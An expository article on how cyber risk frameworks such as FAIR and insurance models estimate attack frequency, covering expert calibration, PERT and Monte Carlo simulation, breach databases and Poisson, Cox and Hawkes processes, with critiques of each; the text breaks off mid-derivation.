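# Attack frequency estimates in cyber risk frameworks and insurance, and their critics

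## How cyber risk frameworks define the likelihood of an attack

Cyber risk quantification estimates how often attacks will harm an organisation and how much the harm will cost. Estimates are usually annual, because budgets and insurance premiums are set by the year. If a company expects ransomware (malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays) to halt its work once in ten years, at a cost of $2 million each time, its expected loss is $200,000 a year. It can compare that figure with the yearly cost of a new safeguard or with its expected loss from fire. Invoices record what an attack cost, but the frequency of attacks is harder to estimate because each one is a choice by someone who is trying to succeed.

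Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a widely taught method, splits the frequency of successful attacks into three quantities: how often attackers get within reach, how often they then try to attack, and how often an attempt succeeds. Both the idea of a yearly figure for crime against computers and doubts about it are much older than FAIR.

### From annual loss expectancy to FAIR

*Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974), a National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) handbook for managers of US federal computer centres, defined a threat's annual loss expectancy as the loss it could cause multiplied by its yearly probability. In the handbook's electric power example, delays of one hour, four hours, eight hours and a day would cost $3,000, $21,000, $67,000 and $260,000, with yearly probabilities of 0.75, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.09. The annual loss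 expectancy was therefore $38,860. A safeguard was worth buying if it cost less per year than the expected loss it removed.

Engineers can look up records of power cuts, but the Bureau conceded that for human acts there was "no easy way to estimate probability of occurrence". It still estimated the losses from fraud by tampering with three programs that pay out money. It assumed that a theft of 1% of the money would certainly be noticed, and that an embezzler would tamper with no more than one program change in ten. The largest program paid out $20 million per cycle and was due for five changes in the coming year, which gave half a fraud a year at $200,000 each, or an expected loss of $100,000 a year. The total for all three programs was $155,000. The Bureau then allowed that such figures might look improbable, and supposed that repeated analysis could reduce the total to $20,000. That reduction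 came from reconsidering the estimate, without new evidence about embezzlers. The Bureau defended the exercise on the grounds that the discipline of attempting the estimate showed which programs needed attention.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) followed an interim document, Reed's *Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1977), and adapted a procedure by Robert Courtney of IBM. It defines annual loss as the estimated impact in dollars multiplied by the estimated number of occurrences per year. The Bureau used annual figures because federal agencies managed their finances by the year. It considered estimates to the nearest factor of ten good enough for most purposes, and its frequency scale ran from once in 300 years to 100 times a day.

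It also showed how to estimate the frequency of a crime with no history. In its example, between a hundred and a thousand people know how to divert a payment cheque by changing the recipient's address. The crime should happen much more often than once in thirty years and probably much less often than once in ten days, which leaves once in three years or once in a hundred days. The choice between them depends on how many people know the trick and whether managers tolerate petty dishonesty. The estimator therefore counts the people in a position to steal and judges how inclined they are to do it, which is close to the approach FAIR later made explicit.

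Jack Jones developed Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), and an introduction to it appeared in 2005. The Open Group, a technology standards consortium, published a taxonomy of FAIR's terms in 2009 and a companion standard on analysis in 2013. It revised both in November 2021 as *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* and *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*. The FAIR Institute, a separate body that promotes the method, issued version 3.0 of the *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* in January 2025. All three documents give the model the same structure. The main difference in wording is that older texts use "vulnerability" for what the Institute now calls "susceptibility". The change is useful because security staff usually use "vulnerability" to mean a flaw in software.

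### The factors and how they multiply

FAIR defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". Before estimating either, the analyst narrows the scenario to one threat, one asset and one effect. "Disgruntled insiders" is too broad. Agee's *FAIR Terminology 101* suggests instead an insider who exploits weak passwords to get at consumer data on a shared drive. Analysts can count how often a scenario happens only when it is this specific. The frequency branch of the model then breaks that frequency into parts.

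| Factor | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss event frequency | How often, in a given period, an attacker's action does harm | Events per year |
| Threat event frequency | How often attackers act in a way that may cause loss, whether or not they succeed | Events per year |
| Contact frequency | How often an attacker is in a position to act against the asset | Events per year |
| Probability of action | The chance that an attacker in contact with the asset decides to act | 0 to 100% |
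| Susceptibility | The chance that an attempt becomes a loss | 0 to 100% |
| Threat capability | The attacker's skill and resources, ranked against other attackers | Percentile |
| Resistance strength | The rank of attacker that the defences can hold off | Percentile |

Two products connect the upper five rows:

Threat event frequency = contact frequency × probability of action

Loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

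The Open Group defines probability of action as the chance that a contact turns into an attempt, so the frequency of attempts equals the frequency of contacts multiplied by the probability of action. Agee gives the formula for the next step, in which the frequency of losses equals the frequency of attempts multiplied by the probability that an attempt causes a loss. Both probabilities lie between zero and one, so the frequency stays the same or falls at each step.

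The FAIR Institute considers a criminal to be in contact with a web application once he knows that it exists and has an open network path to it, so contact need not leave any trace in the defender's logs. The Open Group separates random contact, regular contact (such as a cleaner who passes the desk every evening) and intentional contact, where the attacker seeks out the target. It also compares contact to collisions between two kinds of particle suspended in a fluid, which depend on how many particles there are, how active they are and whether they attract one another. A breach counts only as a threat event until someone detects it, so loss event frequency strictly includes only the losses that victims discover.

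An analyst does not have to fill in every row. The Open Group advises working at the highest level for which good data exist, and going down a level when there is no record of past losses or when the defences have changed. The figures may come from logs, incident records or experts' estimated ranges. The drawback is that an analyst who takes loss event frequency straight from past incidents never writes down a probability of action, so the attackers' decisions affect the figure without anyone having to state an opinion about them.

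### Capability against resistance

An organisation that has counted both attempts and losses can calculate susceptibility as the fraction of attempts that caused a loss. Most have not counted both, so The Open Group suggests estimating it as the probability that the attacker's capability exceeds the defence's resistance. Capability and resistance are rated on the same scale from 0 to 100. An attacker at the 75th percentile is more capable than three quarters of all attackers, and a password rule with a resistance strength at the 80th percentile should stop everyone below that rank. Since neither value is certain, the analyst gives each as a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random pairs of values and counts how often capability is higher.

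The FAIR Institute gives the example of a group of attackers between the 50th and 75th percentiles and a control between the 70th and 90th. If every value within each range is equally likely, only the one-fifth of attackers above the 70th percentile can beat the control, and they do so one time in eight on average. Susceptibility is therefore 1/5 × 1/8, or 2.5%. If the attackers' range moves up five points, to between 55 and 80, two-fifths of them can beat the control, they succeed one time in four on average, and susceptibility rises to 10%.

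A small shift in the ranking has quadrupled the loss event frequency, and nobody can observe the ranking directly. The Institute calls both capability and resistance abstract measurements. The Open Group points out that a rope has a tensile strength in pounds per square inch, which stays the same whatever weight hangs from it, while security controls have no such baseline scale. Because resistance strength is a rank, it also depends partly on the attackers. If attackers in general acquire better tools, an unchanged control falls to a lower percentile.

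### A worked example

Suppose criminals come into contact with a company's payroll portal 200 times a year. They act on 5% of those contacts, or 10 attempts, and 2% of attempts succeed. That gives 0.2 loss events a year, or one every five years on average. If each loss costs $500,000, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A control that costs $30,000 a year and halves susceptibility to 1% saves $50,000 a year, so it is worth having under the Bureau's old rule.

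Halving the number of contacts, or the share of contacts that lead to an attempt, would produce the same 0.1 loss events and the same saving, but the three reductions work differently. A firewall filter cuts contacts by blocking traffic, and a patch closes a hole whether or not the attacker knows about the patch. A deterrent lowers the probability of action only if the attacker notices it and changes his mind.

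### Rates, probabilities and the Poisson process

The 0.2 in the example is a rate, the expected number of events per year, rather than a 20% chance. Unlike a probability, a rate can be larger than one. The Bureau's 1979 guideline, for example, converts "five times a day" into 1,825 times a year. The 1974 handbook had mixed the two. It has managers multiply losses by a "probability of occurrence", but gives one of its three payment programs an expectation of 2.5 frauds a year.

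To get from a rate to the chance of at least one event, the analyst has to assume something about how events fall in time. The usual assumption is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another at a given rate, here a constant one. For a rate λ per year and a period of t years:

P(no event) = e^(−λt)

P(at least one event) = 1 − e^(−λt)

The exponential comes from dividing the year into many short slices. If each of n slices has a λ/n chance of containing an event, the chance that none does is (1 − λ/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λ) as n grows. In the payroll example, each contact has a 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001, chance of ending in a loss, so the chance that all 200 pass without one is 0.999^200, or about 0.819. The chance of at least one loss in the year is therefore about 18%, which matches 1 − e^(−0.2). Over five years the expected number of losses is one, but the chance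 of at least one is only 63%. More than a third of companies with this rate would go five years without a loss, and might well conclude that the estimate had been too high.

For rare events, annual frequency and annual probability are nearly equal. The FAIR Institute treats a frequency of once in 20 years as a 5% probability in the next 12 months, and the Poisson formula gives 4.9%. But at a rate of one event a year, treating the frequency as a probability would give 100%, while the Poisson formula gives 63%.

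The Poisson assumption adds two claims to the rate. The first is that one event does not affect the chance of another. If every successful intruder instead came back once within the same year, losses would arrive in pairs, and one pair every ten years would still average 0.2 losses a year. But the chance of any loss in a given year would drop to about 10%, and every year with a loss would have at least two. That difference would matter to an insurer and its client even though the expected loss is the same. The second claim is that the rate stays constant over time (the process is stationary), so last year's attacks and next year's follow the same distribution, and a longer record always gives a better estimate.

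FAIR leaves the choice of distribution to the analyst. The Open Group mentions the Poisson process in a single sentence, as one option for threat event frequency. FAIR does assume that the risk factors are "independently identically distributed". This presumably means that knowing one factor's value does not help the analyst estimate the others, and that repeated draws of a factor come from one unchanging distribution. The assumption requires much the same stability as a Poisson process, but for every input, and a change in defences may violate it.

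### Where the attacker's decision comes in

Most of the frequency branch applies equally well to storms. A tornado that touches a house always acts on it, so its probability of action is 100% and doesn't change the estimate. Probability of action matters only for what The Open Group calls "thinking" threat agents, and the standard derives it from how the attacker perceives the value of the target, the effort needed, and the risk of getting caught and punished. The Bureau had already named two of these in 1979, when it ranked limiting the profit from dishonesty as the best deterrent to white-collar crime and fear of detection as the second best.

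The Open Group's companion standard on analysis treats these perceptions as parts of a cost-benefit calculation by the attacker. In its examples, thieves try less often when they learn that a company stores less personal data in one place, because the prize is smaller. Encryption raises the effort they expect, and new cameras at a cash machine raise the expected risk. The standard also lists hardening assets as a deterrent, on the basis that many attackers are opportunists who move to easier targets. Hardening therefore lowers the company's probability of action, but the analysis leaves out where the opportunists go next, because FAIR measures risk from the standpoint of the one organisation that bears the loss.

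In the standard, the rate of attempts depends on what attackers want and believe. Analysts should mark a result "unstable" when losses are rare only because attempts are rare and no preventive control is in place. The standard's example is the rogue database administrator, whom few organisations have encountered and few could stop. The label does not change the number. The model also has no rule for combining value, effort and risk into a percentage, so the 5% in the payroll example is the analyst's judgement.

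Critics of the method object that past attack frequencies do not carry over to the future as those of power cuts or storms do, because attackers choose their targets and change their methods when defences change. On this view, the 0.2 estimate reflects how one set of attackers behaved towards one set of defences, and it may stop being accurate once the company acts on it.

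## Expert estimates of attack frequency

A company without a useful record of attacks can still run a FAIR analysis by asking people who know its systems for estimates. They give ranges because they can't know exactly how many attempts a payroll portal, for example, will face next year. A computer then combines the ranges into a range of losses. The reliability of the result depends on how well they judge the limits of their own knowledge.

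### From a worry to a range

The Open Group's *Open FAIR Risk Analysis Process Guide* describes risk analysis as a project that starts with a vague concern, such as a manager's worry after other firms in the industry have been hacked. Its main example comes from Norway, where a regional health authority wondered whether patients who do dialysis at home could send their treatment data to hospitals over the internet. The authority feared that someone might use the connection to plant malware. The analysts drafted three risk questions, on malware, ransomware and the privacy of medical records. They found that they needed at least two analyses, because the authority and the patients stood to lose different things. They also found little data, because ransomware attacks were fairly new.

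The next step is to ask experts for numbers. The Open Group recommends asking about quantities, such as how many work laptops thieves take from cars each year, rather than personal feelings, such as how strong the security system is. In the payroll example from the previous section, suppose the security team estimates 2 to 26 attempts a year, with 8 most likely, and a susceptibility of 0% to 6%, with 1.5% most likely.

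Many analysts turn three such numbers into a curve with PERT (program evaluation and review technique), which engineers developed in 1958 to plan projects. The PERT curve starts at the minimum, peaks at the most likely value and ends at the maximum. Its mean is

(minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6

The PERT distribution is a beta distribution stretched over the range from the minimum a to the maximum b, with a peak at m and shape parameters 1 + 4(m − a)/(b − a) and 1 + 4(b − m)/(b − a). Both payroll ranges give shape parameters of 2 and 4. Their means are 10 attempts a year and a susceptibility of 2%, the same as the earlier single figures.

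A Monte Carlo simulation then multiplies thousands of random draws from the two curves.

| Quantity | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum | Mean | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 | 8 | 26 | 10 | 3.8 to 17.8 |
| Susceptibility | 0% | 1.5% | 6% | 2% | 0.5% to 3.9% |
| Loss events per year | | | | 0.2 | 0.034 to 0.49 |

The company should therefore expect between one loss in about thirty years and one in two years. At $500,000 a loss, that is $17,000 to $245,000 a year. The control that costs $30,000 a year and halves susceptibility pays for itself only if the loss event frequency is above 0.12, and about 35% of the draws fall below that. The control is still worth buying on average, but a better estimate could change the decision, which the company could not see from the single figure of 0.2.

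The range describes uncertainty about the rate, but yearly outcomes vary much more. To simulate them, the computer must also draw a whole number of losses for each run, for instance from a Poisson distribution, and about 83% of the simulated years would then have no loss. *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016), by Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen, sets out a rival method that simulates yearly outcomes without first drawing a rate. According to *MAGIC* (Battaglioni, Rafaiani and colleagues, 2022), an expert gives each kind of event a single probability and a 90% range for its cost, and the computer randomly determines in each run whether the event happens.

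The Open Group suggests that calibration and simulation can make even "initially absurd estimates" more precise while they remain accurate. Calibration might do that, but simulation only multiplies the ranges the experts supply, and neither method adds information about attackers.

*From Reconnaissance to Response* (Hossain and Calboreanu, 2026) illustrates how heavily a simulation can rely on untested inputs. It models the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts, in which criminals tricked the IT help desk by phone. The paper assumes a minimum of 0.5 attempts a year, a most likely value of 1.14 and a maximum of 2. For susceptibility, it takes a public score for how easy a software flaw is to exploit and divides it by the maximum score, giving 73.9%, although the score does not measure how often attempts succeed. These inputs give about 0.84 losses a year. Over 10,000 runs, the simulated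 annual loss had a mean of $92.58 million and a 95th percentile of $122.03 million.

The attack cost MGM over $100 million, but the comparison does not test the simulation, because Hossain and Calboreanu chose the inputs after the event. Their figures are also inconsistent. Their PERT formula gives a mean of about $99 million for those inputs, and chance would shift the mean by well under $1 million over 10,000 runs. A frequency of 0.84 a year would also give the company only a 1.5% chance of avoiding such a loss for five years. The simulation has no check that would alert an analyst to these problems.

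### Calibration training

People usually give ranges that are too narrow. Their 90% ranges typically contain the true value only about half the time, according to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008). The paper describes earlier findings on whether experts do better than novices as mixed. Hubbard trains experts to correct for this overconfidence, so that the things they call 90% probable happen about 90% of the time, according to the operations research society INFORMS (2016) in its review of the 2016 book.

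CIO Wiki's *Calibrated Probability Assessment* describes calibration training as repeated testing with feedback. Analysts answer trivia questions, such as the length of a river, by giving a range, and then see how many of their ranges contain the correct answer. Someone who gives ten 90% ranges should miss about one, but most beginners miss several.

Martin-Vegue (2019), in *Improve Your Estimations with the Equivalent Bet Test*, recommends a way to set the width of a 90% confidence range. The estimator imagines choosing between two bets with the same prize. One pays out if the true value lies inside her range, and the other pays out if she spins a wheel with a 90% chance of winning and wins. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 90% sure of her range and should widen it. If she prefers to bet on the range, it is too wide. When she has no preference, the range matches her confidence.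 The test helps her report her own doubt accurately, but she may still be overconfident.

An expert who gives 2 to 26 attempts as a 90% range expects the truth to fall outside it one time in ten. If the analyst enters those numbers as the minimum and maximum of a PERT curve, the curve allows for nothing outside them, and its middle 90% runs only from 3.8 to 17.8. This range is more than two fifths narrower than the expert's, which undoes much of what the training achieved. Martin-Vegue's 2026 book on cyber risk quantification avoids the problem by asking for percentiles. *The Moon Exploded*, in the newsletter diffuser, explains that the lower figure is the 5th percentile, which the team is 95% sure the real answer exceeds.

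The evidence that training works is encouraging but comes mostly from outside security. Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, writes that training can teach about 85% of people to give 90% ranges that contain the true value about 90% of the time. He cites earlier work for the figure and gives no sample size.

The largest experiment involved about 2,000 national security officials. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. According to ScienceBlog's summary, the training showed officials how overconfident earlier groups had been. Participants were wrong more than a quarter of the time even when completely certain of a judgement, and about 96% of them would have scored better by expressing less confidence in every answer. However, the officials gave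 probabilities for statements, which is a different task from giving a range for a frequency. People can also improve on such a test by becoming less sure of everything, without learning which of their answers are unreliable.

*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* tested forecasts of future events, which are closer to attack estimates than trivia questions are. In a tournament, 153 business students made 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the training's harder version modestly improved their calibration and accuracy. The study was exploratory and compared matched participants. Football forecasters also get results every week, while a company may wait years for a breach.

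Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested training on people who assess risks for a living, including most of the national risk analysts in one European country. The training targeted confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, so the study does not show whether analysts' ranges contain the true value.

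None of these experiments compared security analysts' ranges with the attacks that followed, and such tests appear to be very rare. One reason is that testers can't look up a rate the way they can look up a river's length. Suppose the payroll company goes five years without a loss. That would happen 84% of the time if the true rate were 0.034 a year and 9% of the time if it were 0.49, so the result favours the lower end without ruling out the upper one. A tester would have to pool estimates from many companies, some of which would have changed their defences because of the estimates.

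Bryant, who works on the security of weapon systems, suggests comparing predictions with the results of cyber tests, in which friendly testers attack a system to see which attacks succeed. Many such comparisons could show how well experts judge susceptibility, but not how well they judge the frequency of attempts, because the testers attack when told to.

### Agreement between analysts

Two well-calibrated analysts can still give different ranges for the same company because they know different things. The Open Group warns that the same input data may lead to different results when analysts do not follow a consistent process, and it offers its guide as the remedy. This is plausible, but The Open Group gives no measurement of how much analysts differ with or without the guide. Published comparisons of several analysts' FAIR estimates for the same scenario seem hard to find.

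Bryant notes that individual experts also give different answers to the same problem at different times, and he proposes replacing their direct estimates with a simple formula that they help to build. His example concerns an attacker who already controls one component of a system and wants to attack another. Cyber test experts estimated the probability of success for each of the 45 combinations of five attacker goals, three levels of robustness and three levels of engineering maturity. An earlier version with 720 questions proved impractical. A regression then turned the answers into a weight for each factor. For a component of average robustness, developed with a focus on compliance, the formula gives a 30% chance that the attacker can write malicious data to it.

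The formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and Bryant cites research that such formulas generally beat the judgement of the experts they are based on. Two analysts could still rate a component's robustness differently, but that disagreement is easier to discuss than one about the final estimate. The formula also cannot correct an error that all the experts share.

Battaglioni and colleagues try to remove expert estimates of frequency altogether. They argue that estimates of how often a cyber incident will occur are often subjective because reliable historical data are lacking. Their method, MAGIC, uses questionnaires to score an organisation on its employees' awareness, its maturity, its complexity and its attractiveness to attackers, and calculates the likelihood of an incident from the four scores. Someone still has to fill in the questionnaires, and Battaglioni and colleagues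 had to decide how to combine the scores. One version of MAGIC gives the probability of exactly one successful incident, because it assumes that the organisation will change its security afterwards, so the estimate may no longer hold and a new assessment will be needed.

### Skipping the attacker's decision

Most analysts do not estimate probability of action. Todd Tucker, managing director of the FAIR Institute, says in its draft *Analyst's Guide to Cyber Risk Data Sources* (2025) that they usually estimate threat event frequency directly from the attack patterns they can observe. He reasonably explains that a company's own logs cannot show how its adversaries make decisions. For outside evidence, he suggests attacker profiles from intelligence firms and the police, and industry reports on attackers' motives. FAIR permits skipping probability of action, and the payroll simulation above also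 started from attempts.

Estimating attempts directly hides how much their number could change. Suppose one company has 200 contacts a year with criminals, who act on 5% of them, and another has 10 contacts with criminals who act every time. Both record 10 attempts a year. If stolen payroll data becomes more valuable and criminals become twice as willing to act, the first company will face 20 attempts, while the second will still face 10 unless more criminals find it. A deterrent that changed criminals' minds half the time would cut attempts to 5 at both companies, but an analyst who had estimated only attempts would have to guess the new total. The Open Group tells analysts to split the estimate into contacts and the probability that criminals act when they want to evaluate a control that deters attackers, but this requires a figure that the company's logs cannot supply.

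Analysts who skip a step can also assume a value without noticing. Bryan Smith of Safe Security, which sells software for FAIR analysis, says the most common mistake among new analysts is to treat contacts as attempts, for example by counting each log entry from a firewall that protects a website. This assumes that the probability of action is 100%. In the payroll example, it would raise the number of attempts from 10 to 200 and the number of losses from 0.2 to 4 a year.

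Some analysts estimate the attacker's decision to act separately. ISACA's *Evidence-Based Prioritization of Cybersecurity Threats* treats contact frequency as the likelihood that an organisation comes to an attacker's attention, and probability of action as the likelihood that the attacker then targets it in a campaign. This lets others see and challenge the judgement, but does not make it easier. Bryant leaves the question of whether an attacker will act to intelligence experts and estimates only whether an attack would succeed. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) adds that contact frequency and susceptibility are also hard to estimate in day-to-day operations, so an analyst who splits the estimate may end up with several weak figures instead of one.

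### Milliman's objections

*Know your cyber blind spots* (Harner, Beck and Fleisher, 2020), a white paper from the actuarial consultancy Milliman, objects that PERT builds a whole curve from three guesses and that analysts then run simulations on it as if it were a historical record. As a result, it argues, decision-makers cannot tell how much of the result comes from the guesses. It also objects that analysts ask experts for the absolute probability of a loss with little context, and that PERT amplifies the errors in their answers.

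The FAIR Institute answers that FAIR requires neither PERT nor expert estimates. This is true of the standard, but Tucker's guide for the institute presents PERT curves and Monte Carlo simulation as the usual way to model uncertainty in FAIR. An unsure expert can also give a wider range.

Under PERT, however, widening the range to reflect uncertainty can also raise the mean. Suppose an expert thinks one attempt a year is most likely but cannot rule out 100. With a minimum of zero, the PERT mean is (0 + 4 + 100) / 6, or about 17 attempts a year, which is 17 times her most likely value. Almost all of that mean comes from the maximum, which she knows least about. Harner and colleagues cite a similar warning that PERT gives no useful results when the minimum or maximum is a very large multiple of the most likely value.

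The lognormal distribution, which Hubbard and Seiersen use for costs, is an alternative to PERT. It has a long upper tail and needs only the two ends of a 90% range. For the payroll company, a lognormal curve with 90% of its weight between 2 and 26 attempts has nearly the same mean as PERT (9.8 against 10), but it gives a 5% chance of more than 26 attempts, while PERT gives none.

The complaint about absolute probabilities is harder to answer by changing the curve. Harner and colleagues prefer causal models, which ask experts how one factor affects another and calculate the overall probability from their answers. In their phishing example, a company's readiness depends on how many staff have passed training, how often staff leave, and how well the spam filter works. The company can observe all three and correct the model as results come in. FAIR also breaks a hard question into smaller ones,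 but some of these, such as an attacker's percentile rank, are no easier to check than the original. However, the causal model in the phishing example does not help predict how many phishing emails criminals will send or how convincing they will be.

Harner and colleagues also object to drawing frequency and severity independently. They point out that a state-backed group might launch many minor attacks to gather information and create a false sense of security, and then one serious attack. The Open Group's advice to run a separate analysis for each group of attackers solves part of this problem, since petty criminals and spies then get their own frequencies and costs, but frequency and severity can still be related within a single group. An analyst who also separates minor attacks from serious ones treats the state-backed group's minor attacks as unrelated to its serious one.

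## Counts of recorded breaches and the models fitted to them

Analysts who distrust experts' ranges can count past breaches instead. Several public databases list them, and researchers have fitted models to this data to estimate how often breaches occur and whether they are becoming more common.

### How a breach gets into a database

The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC), a Californian non-profit, keeps a list of data breaches that have become public in the US since 2005. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, called it the largest public dataset of its type. It held 4,571 breaches by September 2015 and 8,871 by 2018. Each entry gives the date the breach became public, the organisation, the type of breach and, where known, the number of records exposed. The list mixes attacks with accidents. The part that Edwards and colleagues studied included 627 cases of lost,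 discarded or stolen laptops and other portable devices, and 469 hacks.

Hackmageddon, which Paolo Passeri founded in 2011, lists attacks of all kinds around the world that he finds in public reports and judges significant. A third of the entries are attacks on US targets, and more than a quarter affect several countries. The VERIS Community Database also covers more than data breaches, but it is relatively small and records fewer attacks each year, according to *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023).

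An attack appears in one of these lists only if the victim notices it, someone makes it public, and the compiler finds the report. By January 2015, 48 of the 50 US states had laws that required organisations to disclose the loss of sensitive customer data, but the laws differed in what they covered. Hospitals had to report any breach of more than 500 medical records, so medical breaches are probably over-represented in the PRC list.

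Informal surveys of security professionals suggest that 60% to 89% of incidents go unreported. Edwards and colleagues doubt these figures and see no obvious reason why unreported breaches should follow a different pattern, although they allow that large breaches may be more likely to become public. If every breach had the same independent chance p of being listed, a Poisson process with rate λ would produce a list with rate pλ. The list would have the right pattern but, on the surveys' figures, would undercount breaches by a factor of 2.5 to 9. Trends are a bigger problem, because the share of breaches that organisations report can change. If it rose from 11% to 40%, the list would more than triple even if the number of breaches stayed the same.

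The databases also omit organisations that have not had a breach, so nobody can divide the count by the number at risk to get a rate per organisation. Edwards and colleagues estimated 0.2 malicious breaches a day across the US, or 73 a year. If 100,000 organisations were at risk, each could expect one breach in about 1,400 years; with a million at risk, the interval would be about 14,000 years. If the databases recorded only one breach in nine, the intervals would shorten to about 150 and 1,500 years. The number at risk also changes over time, and if it doubled while the count stayed level, the rate per organisation would halve. Insurers know how many companies they cover, so their claims records do not have this gap.

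### A stable frequency from 2005 to 2015

Edwards and colleagues tested for a trend in data breaches at a time when security companies were reporting alarming increases. They used the 2,253 PRC breaches with a known number of exposed records and classified most of them as either negligent (about 1,400, such as lost devices and accidental publication) or malicious (781, covering hacking, insiders and payment card fraud).

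A constant Poisson process fitted the number of breaches per day very badly, because there were more days with no breaches and more days with many than a constant rate would produce. A negative binomial distribution fitted well. This distribution arises when events follow a Poisson process whose rate is random, and Edwards and colleagues suggest that different organisations may have different rates. Those differences alone would not explain the fit, because independent Poisson counts with different constant rates add up to another Poisson count. The total rate has to vary from day to day, which could happen if, as they also suggest, companies announce bad news on Fridays or before holidays.

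In the usual form of the negative binomial, the variance is

μ + μ²/α

where μ is the mean and α controls the extra spread. Malicious breaches had a mean of 0.200 a day and an α of about 1.9, so their variance was only 11% higher than a Poisson process would give. For negligent breaches, with a mean of 0.364 and an α of about 0.94, it was 39% higher. Most of the departure from a constant rate therefore came from accidents.

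To test for a trend, Edwards and colleagues modelled the logarithm of the daily mean as a polynomial in time. They chose its degree with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter. The best polynomial for both kinds of breach was a constant, and breaches of at least 500,000 records showed no trend either. But the penalty makes small trends hard to detect. With 781 malicious breaches, this test would probably have missed steady growth of 3% a year, which adds up to about a third over ten years.

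Edwards and colleagues also argued that the large increases in industry reports could be due to chance. The security company Symantec had reported 62% more breaches in 2013 than in 2012 and, after a correction to one very large breach, 282% more exposed records. In simulations from the fitted model, records rose by that much in 17.6% of year-to-year changes, which is plausible because a single huge breach can dominate a year's total. They found that the number of breaches rose by 62% in 14.0% of cases, but this is inconsistent with their own parameters, which imply about 206 breaches a year with a standard deviation of about 16. With those parameters, a 62% rise would almost never happen. If the real number of breaches does vary that much from year to year, the rate is not constant.

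Their forecasts, which assumed that the status quo would continue, put the chance of at least one malicious breach of 10 million records or more at 53.6% in the year from September 2015 and 88.9% over three years (86.2% elsewhere in the article). The three-year figure is about what a constant rate would produce. A 53.6% chance in one year implies 0.77 such breaches a year, which gives a 90% chance over three years under the Poisson formula.

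To test the model, they fitted it to data up to September 2014 and simulated the following year 50,000 times. In the actual year, breaches exposed 80 million records at the health insurer Anthem and 37 million at the dating site Ashley Madison. The total number of exposed records stayed within the model's 95% interval, but only 1.08% of the simulations included breaches of both sizes. The interval was so wide that the model could hardly fail, and the test was mainly of the size of breaches. Better evidence for the estimated rates is that adding the last year of data barely changed them.

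One explanation Edwards and colleagues offer for the stable frequency is that attackers and defenders improve at about the same speed. In that case the constant rate would depend on continued spending on defence, and a company that stopped improving could not rely on it.

### Counts since 2015

Hackmageddon shows a different trend. Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet give these totals:

| Year | Attacks recorded |
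|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,310 |
| 2019 | 1,788 |
| 2020 | 2,321 |
| 2021 | 2,528 |
| 2022 | 2,649 |

The total doubled in four years, which chance cannot explain if the rate was constant. The comparison with the PRC list is loose, because Hackmageddon covers later years, more countries and more kinds of attack. The VERIS database shrank while Hackmageddon grew, so the direction of the trend depends partly on which database is used. Attacks that exploited an identified software flaw also rose sharply between 2020 and 2021. Boumezoued and colleagues suggest that hackers were more active during the pandemic and that defenders were monitoring software flaws more closely and naming them more often, but the counts alone cannot separate these two causes.

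In a 2019 conference talk, *Predicting Cyber-Attacks using the 'Hawkes' R Package*, Boumezoued, Hillairet and Bessy-Roland found that the PRC data also changed over time, with a clear downward trend in theft and loss. They tested whether the number of breaches in one month predicts the number in the next, which it would not do under a constant Poisson process. The current month explained 15% of the variation in the following month in one regression, and between 72% and 78% in three others. The link was much stronger among breaches of one type or at one type of organisation. This rules out a constant rate but does not show that one breach leads to another, because a steady decline in theft over several years would also make months with few breaches follow one another.

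### Letting the rate change

The simplest fix is a time-varying Poisson process, in which the rate is a function λ(t) and the expected number of events in a period is the area under the curve of λ(t) over that period. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that multiplies a factor for a firm's characteristics, such as its sector and size, by a factor for the date. Events remain independent once the rate is known. The weakness is that a forecaster has to decide how the curve continues. Hackmageddon's total grew by an average of 19% a year from 2018 to 2022 but by only 5% in the last year of that period, and extending these two growth rates gives very different forecasts.

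In a Cox process, the rate is random and many firms can share it. Awiszus and colleagues give the example of a newly discovered flaw in widely used software, which raises the risk for all its users at once. Suppose all firms have a rate of 0.1 losses a year in three years out of four, and 0.5 in the fourth. The average is 0.2, the same as the payroll company's rate, and a firm's chance of at least one loss in a year is 17%, compared with 18% at a constant rate of 0.2. The difference is small for a single firm but large for an insurer. An insurer covering 1,000 such firms would average 200 losses a year, but it would have about 100 in most years and about 500 in a bad one. If the firms were independent, the total would rarely differ from 200 by more than 30.

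A Hawkes process creates clusters in another way, because each event raises the rate of further events for a while:

λ(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − t_i))

Here μ is the base rate, the sum runs over all past events at times t_i, α is the jump in the rate after each event, and β sets how quickly the jump fades. Each event directly causes an average of α/β further events, which is the area under its fading jump.

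Suppose the base rate is 2 events a month and each event causes 0.5 more on average. The 2 base events cause 1 more, which causes 0.5, which causes 0.25, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … is 4, so the long-run mean is 4 events a month. The general formula is

long-run mean = μ / (1 − α/β)

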